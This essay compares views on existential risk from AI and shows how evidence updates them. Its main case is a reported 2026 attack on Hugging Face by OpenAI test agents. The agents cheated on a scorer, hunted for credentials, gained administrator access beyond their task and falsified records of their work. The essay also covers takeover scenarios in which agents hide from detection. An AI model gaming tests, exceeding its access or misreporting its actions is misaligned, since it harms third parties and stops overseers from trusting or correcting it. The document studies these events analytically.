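Most of these steps are familiar reasons for taking Carlsmith's premises 3 to 5 seriously, but the book presents them with unusual confidence. The authors also put the whole burden of proof on developers and compare developers' understanding of their own systems to alchemy.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty that stops the research everywhere. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If a country built a dangerous data center anyway and ignored every warning, they would have other countries destroy the data center.

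People can support a ban while being much less sure of disaster. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A lawmaker who thought there was a 10% chance of extinction could reasonably vote for it.

#### The strongest objections to the book

Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, argued in her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that their claim that humanity gets only one attempt depends on a sudden jump in capability, which the book hardly defends. If AI improves gradually, researchers can test their methods on systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that there must still be a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried, and that tests on weaker systems may not show what it will do.

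That is true, but a surgeon's first operation on a living patient is also a first attempt, and practice makes it much less likely to go wrong. The book's conclusion follows only if lessons from weaker systems are nearly useless for stronger ones. Deceptive alignment is the best reason to think they might be, since a system that could win would have a motive that earlier systems lacked.

The philosopher William MacAskill doubted the comparison with evolution because developers, unlike evolution, can change course. He also thought the book moved too quickly from imperfect alignment to catastrophe. For example, an AI with somewhat wrong goals might dislike risk and prefer a safe deal with people to a gamble on taking over.

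Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected in January 2026 that the pessimistic argument tacitly assumes an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Commenters on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a forum discussion of his essay, replied that this is a conclusion pessimists argue for at length. One added that even a very complicated set of goals could make an AI behave like a ruthless sociopath.

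The commenters are right that the assumption isn't hidden, but their reply doesn't resolve Amodei's doubt. Today's models seem to have a jumble of habits and inclinations, and it's unclear whether more capable ones would single-mindedly pursue one goal instead. The book's warning still holds despite these objections, but its certainty is much harder to defend, because the title is a fair summary only if each of the five steps is almost beyond doubt.

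### Serious but manageable risk

Carlsmith and Christiano accept many of the same dangers but think people can change the odds. For instance, if better alignment research halved Carlsmith's original 40% estimate for premise 3, his overall estimate would fall from about 5% to 2.6%.

People who consider the risk manageable can still think it is large. In April 2023, Christiano gave a 22% probability to an AI takeover and 46% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. Those estimates put him closer to Yudkowsky than to most AI researchers, but unlike Yudkowsky, he sees a great deal of room to reduce the risk.

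Amodei is the best-known AI company leader who holds this view. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

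In his January essay, Amodei called disaster plausible but not inevitable and criticized both "doomers" and people who dismiss the risks, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he thought the doom-laden talk of 2023 and 2024 often sounded like religion or science fiction, but he also wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023.

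#### The case for slowing down

By September, Amodei had concluded that care was no longer enough and that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

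His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

- Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
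- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying alignment on them, he writes, was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would spend the time on alignment, testing, running companies more carefully, and working out what happens inside models.

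This is a reasonable answer to people who ask why he didn't support the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023. It also means the timing of a slowdown matters, since a year gained now would be worth more than a year gained then.

In late November, Amodei proposed turning much of this into law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposal, which would apply only to the leading companies. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine their models, and regulators could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A much more capable model couldn't help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. Regulators could also stop a company from training or deploying models beyond certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match.

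That last rule would put the burden of proof on developers only above the thresholds. Amodei's essay gives no values for them. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei presents this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, and he says self-regulation isn't enough because one company that refuses to take part could endanger the public.

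He still opposes stopping AI development entirely. He says authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and everyone else would lose its benefits, which he thinks could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

#### Objections from both directions

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view "the operational excellence theory of alignment", the idea that competent, moderately cautious companies can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

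Mowshowitz also doubts the strategy that Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. But he admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Rivals will copy the speed as well as the practices, and the speed may matter more if the practices aren't good enough to control superintelligence.

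Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. When Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown that kept the companies in the same order would benefit it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers see the essay as a marketing ploy, while others see a plan that falls far short of the ban they think is needed.

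Anthropic's interests are a good reason to want laws and outside inspectors instead of promises, but we can't judge from them whether Amodei is right about the danger. The missing thresholds are a bigger weakness in his position. Someone who believes good choices make AI safe enough, and promises to stop if they don't, should be able to say roughly what evidence would change their mind.

### AI as normal technology

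Narayanan and Kapoor published their original essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did, and don't claim it is harmless. They call it "normal" because they think we should treat it as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a new capability, such as a model that can write code, and innovation turns the capability into a useful product. Diffusion happens as people learn to use the product and as organizations and laws change around it. Factory owners took decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to reorganize their factories.

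Each stage has its own limits on speed, and better AI doesn't remove the limits on later stages. The 2025 companion guide to the essay AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious. The guide also warns against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

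Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so they see many chances to shape what happens between a breakthrough and its effects. Their view resembles the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, but adds a theory of why the checkpoints would come slowly enough for people to use them.

#### Power without superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether greater intelligence would bring control. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people get most of theirs from tools, knowledge and institutions. They see AI as another of these tools, so improving it makes the people who use it more capable.

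They therefore expect few real-world tasks in which AI far outperforms people, as it does in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

They claim that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A company can limit what a system has access to, monitor it, and require approval for important actions, as it already does with employees and software. A system would have to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone used it for major ones. They think recursive self-improvement won't produce superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside its technical design.

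In Carlsmith's terms, they mainly reject premises 4 and 5. They treat their own account as the default because they think history supports it, and they expect anyone who thinks AI is different to show why.

Their preferred policy is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harms that nobody can predict in detail. It includes better reporting of AI failures and stronger defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics, whatever their cause. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, since this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those few failed. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may consider such restrictions essential.

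#### Criticisms of the thesis

Slow diffusion protects us only from dangers that depend on diffusion. A terrorist group doesn't need to wait for hospitals and courts to adopt AI before using it to design a pathogen. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as training ends. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before OpenAI had released them. Narayanan and Kapoor's account is much more convincing about effects on jobs than about risks like these.

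Critics also think the comparison between AI alone and people using AI may stop mattering. For years after computers beat the world chess champion, a human working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. By around 2013, the human added nothing. If the same happened in planning or research, AI would be making the decisions, even if people still owned it and called it a tool.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that our ancestors had no evolutionary need to be the best possible forecasters, so we shouldn't expect AI to stop near our level. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he misread them, because they never claimed that biology sets the limit. They think good forecasters with the right data and tools already come close to the best possible performance, since much of politics is unpredictable.

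Their two predictions are at least testable. Tests by the Forecasting Research Institute suggest that language models now forecast better than ordinary members of the public but still trail superforecasters, by a shrinking margin. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 persuaded people better than human debaters did more often than not when it had personal information about its opponents. This makes the prediction about persuasion look less secure but doesn't refute it, because changing someone's opinion in a debate is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

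The claim that control is easy is the least convincing part of the thesis. A system that behaves well in minor jobs may be deceptively aligned, and OpenAI's agents escaped restrictions their developers had designed to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor call their core thesis a very weak claim that many readers already accept. But readers can agree that AI's effects depend on deployment and still doubt that AI is easy to control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeds.

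#### What they share with the authors of *AI 2027*

The two groups published a joint statement in *Asterisk* in late 2025. They agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that alignment remains unsolved, and that nobody should let AI control critical systems yet. They supported transparency and auditing, and wanted governments to get better at tracking what AI companies do. They also thought that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

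They also agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether strong AGI is likely to arrive and spread that soon. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is a comfortable middle position, and say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

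### Present harms first

Some critics think talk of extinction does damage whether or not the danger is real. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, sees it as a diversion by people who invest heavily in the companies they warn about. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and loss of privacy.

Many of these critics also reject the premises. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the idea that AI could escape control and destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative, and doesn't believe a superintelligence would fail to care about our values. Others take no firm position on the distant future and object only to the priority it receives.

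Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their case as the Distraction Argument. Slightly shortened, it goes:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies focus the public on future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
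3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

They question whether the effects exist and, where they do, what causes them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing down risks. Politicians haven't ignored present harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

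They also deny that attention to one problem must take attention away from another. A 2023 analysis by Grunewald found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while concern about existential risk rose. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data might help people now but do nothing to prevent a takeover.

This is a good reply to the claim that worry about extinction has crowded out all other concerns. It does less to show that there has been no distraction, because interest in present harms might have grown faster without the competition. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the 2023 pause.) But even a sound Distraction Argument wouldn't make any of Carlsmith's premises less likely. It would show that talking about the risk has drawbacks, which we would have to weigh against the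 risk.

#### The assumptions behind the literature

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticize the existential-risk literature. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, narrowed 188 distinct results to 81 peer-reviewed papers, and looked for assumptions the papers left unstated or undefended.

Many papers treated AI and humans as rivals, and took success at games and benchmarks as a sign of general ability. Many also linked losing control of AI to its becoming conscious or self-aware, often without explaining how that would happen. Papers commonly calculated probabilities and dates, and Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make speculation look precise and turn its authors into "experts". Almost no papers discussed the chips, money, institutions and politics that AI depends on.

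They suggest asking several questions about any such scenario. Does the author define AI by its performance in closed games? Does the author assume that capabilities will keep growing, or explain what would make them grow? Who owns the infrastructure? Does the author or their employer benefit from the attention? They conclude that most of these futures are "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, and that policymakers should look first at how companies and governments use AI now.

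The questions are useful, and any forecast that leaves out chips and institutions has a serious gap. But peer-reviewed papers are an unrepresentative sample of this debate, because much of the case for existential risk appeared in books and in reports like Carlsmith's. His argument depends on planning and strategic awareness, neither of which requires consciousness. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases miss some views, but they are referring to the views of critics.

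Their complaint about probabilities also applies to their own conclusion. A policymaker who gives existential risk low priority has judged either that it is unlikely or that it can't be reduced, even if nobody writes down a number.

### People who combine these views

Many people fit none of the four descriptions. Some expect AI to transform the world and think the main danger is going too slowly. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone with this outlook can accept that powerful AI is coming without accepting that it will seek power, and may put the burden of proof on those who want to delay it.

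Thorstad doubts the evidence for an intelligence explosion and argues that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Kasirzadeh starts from many of the same harms as Gebru and Kaltheuner but argues that these harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions matter more than raw intelligence, but expect those institutions to stop serving people as AI replaces human work.

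Leggett, whose paper Bareis and colleagues single out as an exception in their review, argues that we have already built something like a superintelligence. It is a corporate market machine that manipulates people better than any human could and has one goal, a return on capital. On this view, critics of technology companies and people who fear a misaligned AI are worried about the same kind of thing.

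Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing worldviews can produce an inconsistent set of beliefs. It would be inconsistent, for example, to expect superintelligence within two years and also expect ordinary regulation to have decades to adapt. But they say a reader can accept their economic views without their views on safety. Such a reader might expect AI to change most jobs slowly and still want strict limits on how developers use their best models before release.

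## How the same evidence supports different conclusions

A worldview affects what people learn from new evidence in three ways. It gives them a prior, which is their credence in a claim before they see the evidence. It shapes their likelihoods, which are how probable they think the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. It also suggests a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar to the new one. People who differ on any of these can study the same event carefully and end up disagreeing more than before.

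### Priors and likelihoods

Bayes' rule combines a prior with likelihoods. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

In the eight-week study, the concerned group's final median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Evidence that both sides consider three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't would triple each side's odds. A concerned person's odds would rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. A skeptic's odds would rise from about 0.0012 to 0.0036, a probability of about 0.36%.

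Both have tripled their odds, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from about 20 percentage points to more than 42. The skeptic gave the evidence as much weight as the concerned person did, but may seem to have ignored it. The skeptic would need five independent pieces of evidence this strong to rise above 20%, and by then the concerned person would be at about 98%.

The concerned person and the skeptic may also disagree about the factor of three. Suppose AI agents attack another company. The concerned person thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing such an attack by now if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, which gives the factor of three. The skeptic might think careless companies would have such accidents whether or not the danger is real. Or the skeptic might think truly dangerous AI would have hidden better, which makes a clumsy attack only half as likely if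 the danger is real.

| | Concerned person | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 20% | 0.12% |
| Skeptic agrees on the factor of three | 43% | 0.36% |
| Skeptic thinks the attack equally likely either way | 43% | 0.12% |
| Skeptic thinks it half as likely if the danger is real | 43% | 0.06% |

In the last row, the same attack moves the two people in opposite directions, and neither has made a mistake in arithmetic.

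Bayes' rule does limit what people can claim, though. With likelihoods of 60% and 20%, the concerned person would have had to become less worried if no attack had happened:

(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 0.11

Someone who would have stayed at 20% through a quiet year can't consistently move to 43% after an attack.

### Choosing a reference class

A prior often starts from a reference class. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with electricity and the internet, and objects to treating it as something like a separate species, as the gorilla comparison does. Electricity never competed with anyone for control, while gorillas now depend on what humans decide, so the choice of reference class largely determines the prior.

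Neither class gives a precise number. Under a crude rule from the mathematician Laplace, something that has never happened in n similar cases has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. If AI follows 20 major technologies that didn't destroy humanity, the rule gives about 4.5%. Getting down to 0.12% would take more than 800 such technologies. So a very low figure has to rest on reasons why people keep technologies under control, and those reasons may not apply to one that can act by itself. The species class is even weaker statistical evidence, because there are few cases and no earlier species designed the one that overtook it.

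Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* starts from past warnings of technological catastrophe. Its two writers have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from exaggerated ones, and they find that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. That is a fair reason to assign a low prior probability to a new warning, but it can't show that any particular warning is false.

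How much early accidents count as evidence also depends on what AI is compared to. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, notes that coal mining and meatpacking had chaotic early years before safety rules caught up. If AI resembles them, early accidents are normal and are weak evidence about whether it will stay dangerous. Thompson also gives a good reason to doubt the comparison. Cars changed the world but never turned themselves into something more dangerous.

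### What investigators found about the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case so far of AI agents escaping their developer's control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the roughly 1,200 agents involved sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack took part in it.

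OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack did not raise their scores.

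Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and looked for access and credentials that might help the group. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A few refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". From 13 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own networks, where they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster.

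The three investigators had only six days, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them, and they didn't study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes three similar incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, including one in which a Claude agent tried to manipulate people during an authorized cybersecurity test. If each incident were independent evidence that tripled the odds, together they would raise the skeptic's probability from 0.12% to about 3%. But the companies train agents in similar ways and had similar gaps in their monitoring, so the incidents probably count for much less.

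### Early power-seeking

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives the most alarming interpretation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She imagines agents hiding inside an AI company, getting newer models to join them and weakening the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could come to control how it built future AI.

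The attack fits the definition of power-seeking quite well. The agents sought access because it might help with something else, and nobody had asked them to. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, and the attack is better evidence for it than the blackmail experiments because no researcher had written a story for the agents to act out.

In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus takes some comfort in the system having only tried to cheat on a test, without setting itself a high-level goal. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the argument for instrumental convergence doesn't depend on an AI seeking power for its own sake. But the scope of the goal still matters, since an agent whose goal is a good score has much less reason to keep power after the test than one with plans for the next century. Cotra's "50%" describes how far she thinks behavior has moved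 toward a takeover, not the probability of one.

Marcus still wants AI companies to slow down or pause, and to be liable for the harm they cause. So people can doubt that the agents had ambitions of their own and still want strict policies.

### A security failure

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from September 2026, calls the incidents "primarily a security story". Narayanan and Kapoor think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack, but they don't think those methods will be enough as agents improve. Moussouris, who runs a security company, describes the attack as "a model doing exactly what it was told, in ways nobody anticipated".

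OpenAI's own tests give the security explanation some support. Its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI also says that if the monitoring it was using by August had been running on these tests, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI made that judgment after studying the attack in detail.

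Moussouris's description is harder to accept, because the task instructions limited the agents to one specified weakness. The agents understood this, which is why they worried so much about the scorer. Poor security also doesn't explain why the attack happened in 2026. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that companies had run tests like this for years and that the models had become more capable.

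The security explanation is therefore compatible with the power-seeking one. Weak security can allow an incident, but the incident also requires an agent that exploits the weakness. The practical question is which problem people can fix more reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment, while researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone won't prevent such incidents as agents improve.

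### Proof that failures get caught

Narayanan and Kapoor also see support for their "continuity hypothesis". Agents' bad behavior became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. If this pattern continues, people will get many chances to learn from small failures before a large one.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) even says that we should welcome incidents like this one, because they expose weaknesses before a deliberate attacker does. It compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 to measure the early internet. A bug made it overwhelm about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network, and the shock led to the first national computer emergency response team.

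The same case could make someone more worried. The team started with four part-time workers, and it took until about 2005 to build a working international network. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that we won't have that long this time.

"Caught" also needs qualification. An OpenAI team noticed signs of the agents' unauthorized activity in late May, but the managers handling a related security problem in July didn't understand its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to it until four days later. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained falsified records of what an agent had done, but where the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. We therefore can't infer much from the attack about how quickly people would notice agents that were hiding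 from them. And because we only hear about failures that somebody caught, we can't learn from a list of them how many went unnoticed.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for apparently treating the incident's limited damage as a reason to worry less. Alexander compares this to learning that you have cancer and feeling reassured because the first symptom is a mild cough. He thinks the incident shows that AI can go rogue, and he thinks we already have other reasons to expect later cases to be worse.

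Alexander is right that a mild first case is weak evidence of safety if a danger grows. But doctors have followed millions of patients and seen that cancer grows, and nobody has comparable records for AI. By comparing AI to cancer, Alexander assumes much of what Cowen would dispute. A mild first case should also make us somewhat less worried about one scenario, in which the first visible failure is too severe to recover from.

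A warning can also lower the risk by changing what people do. In late July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Alexander reports that the letter made *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, more optimistic by a few percentage points.

### Which predictions came first

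Almost any theory can explain an event after it happens, so predictions made beforehand should count for more. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of the misalignment that *AI 2027* had described. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would train models to complete long tasks, and that this training would give the models goals based on success at those tasks. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is judging his own prediction, but it came out more than a year before the attack.

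The evidence supports the scenario's prediction about training, but the prediction that such systems will eventually seize power remains untested. The boat-racing agent had already shown a simple version of the problem, so someone who never believed in an AI takeover could have predicted more elaborate cheating. Even people who were already worried got important details wrong. Before the investigation, for example, Cotra had assumed that only a few agents were involved and that they wanted the answer keys.

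Narayanan and Kapoor's record is more mixed. They now say that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. Those are significant errors for people who had said control didn't seem particularly hard, but admitting them makes their claim that the continuity hypothesis held up more credible. They say one test of their framework is whether the public reaction changes how companies behave. The training pauses are some evidence that it does, but they are too short to be conclusive.

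### Explanations that fit any outcome

Two people can reasonably have different priors if each would change their mind after enough evidence. Someone whose explanation would have fit any outcome equally well does not meet that condition.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes three common dismissals of the attack: that it was a marketing stunt, that agents have no real intentions, and that the models were imitating hacker stories from their training data. Casey Newton, who wrote the column and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that a company gains little from admitting it lost control of its product. The claim about intentions may be true, but someone could say the same after a successful takeover, so it isn't evidence about how likely a takeover is. The training-data explanation might also be correct, but models that imitate stories about dangerous AI could still be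 dangerous.

The security explanation is just as empty if it means only that somebody made a mistake, because almost every escape, including OpenAI's second one in September, involves some flaw in the defenses. Its supporters have to say which precautions would be enough before it can be tested, as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they claim that known methods would have stopped the July attack.

Worried people can make the same kind of error. If they count bad behavior as evidence of danger and good behavior as evidence of deception, no behavior could reassure them. The possibility of deceptive alignment is a good reason to give little weight to an agent's performance in a test it recognizes, but not to ignore every result. People who worry about it should say in advance what good behavior they would accept as evidence of safety.

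### Benchmark gains and slow adoption

The economic evidence also supports different conclusions. By May 2026, METR's time horizons had grown from minutes to at least 16 hours in about three years. The same month, Thompson observed that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and jobs and wages were still increasing for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says there is still no job from 2022 that AI can do from start to finish.

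Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this combination. In September 2025, AI as Normal Technology said that AI's effects would be slow and gradual even if its capabilities kept advancing rapidly. They told readers that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 was no reason to move toward their view, and that a new breakthrough would be no reason to move away from it. This is consistent, but it means that only fast effects, and not capability gains alone, can count against their view.

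The slow economic effects of AI so far are only weak evidence that it will change the economy gradually. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects the changes to take decades. In *AI 2027*, robots take over the economy only after AI has automated AI research. Both views are therefore compatible with an ordinary economy in the middle of 2026. To use invented figures, suppose such an economy was 95% likely on the slow view and 80% likely on the fast one. Someone evenly split between the two views should then move only to about 54% for the slow view.

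People also disagree about what the adoption figures mean. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which many people cite as proof of rapid adoption. AI as Normal Technology replies that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor say each side seems to become more certain as new data arrive.

One of their own examples suggests that adoption can speed up suddenly. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models until GPT-5 began choosing a model for each user, and then use rose sharply. Some slow adoption may come from bad product design, which a company can fix much faster than a hospital can reorganize. Adoption is also much faster inside AI companies, as OpenAI researchers' heavy use of agents shows.

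An older forecast suggests that each side may be better at predicting different things. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate, and say he has conceded that those about society were mostly wrong. This is a reason to trust people like Kokotajlo more about what AI will be able to do, and people like Narayanan and Kapoor more about how quickly the economy will change. It isn't a reason to trust either group more about loss of control, which could happen inside a company before the rest of the economy has adopted the technology.

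### What should change each side's mind

These observations would be much less likely on one view than on the other, so they should change people's estimates.

| Question | Should worry a skeptic more | Should worry a concerned person less |
|---|---|---|
| Do known controls work? | Agents keep escaping from companies that use them properly | Escapes become rare even as agents become more capable |
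| Do agents hide from people? | Agents conceal a plan from their developers for weeks | Outside investigators with full records keep looking and find nothing |
| What do agents do with access? | They copy themselves elsewhere or resist being shut down | They stop and ask for help when a task is impossible |
| Who notices failures first? | Victims and outsiders | The developer's own monitoring, before any harm |
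| How quickly does the economy change? | AI does whole jobs soon after it can do the separate tasks | Effects stay gradual through many years of better AI |

The evidence from the July attack is mixed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure, which is mildly reassuring. But they didn't stop when their tasks were impossible, and the victim reported the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

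At the end of August 2026, Cotra also predicted that agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company within six months. If nobody has found one by March 2027, that won't prove her wrong, because agents could have the ability without using it, and a successful hidden presence would be hard to find. A company could test the ability by telling agents to hide in a sealed copy of its systems while an independent team searched for them. If the team found them easily, Cotra should worry less about the next few years, and if it didn't, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why they believed control was keeping up with agents' abilities.
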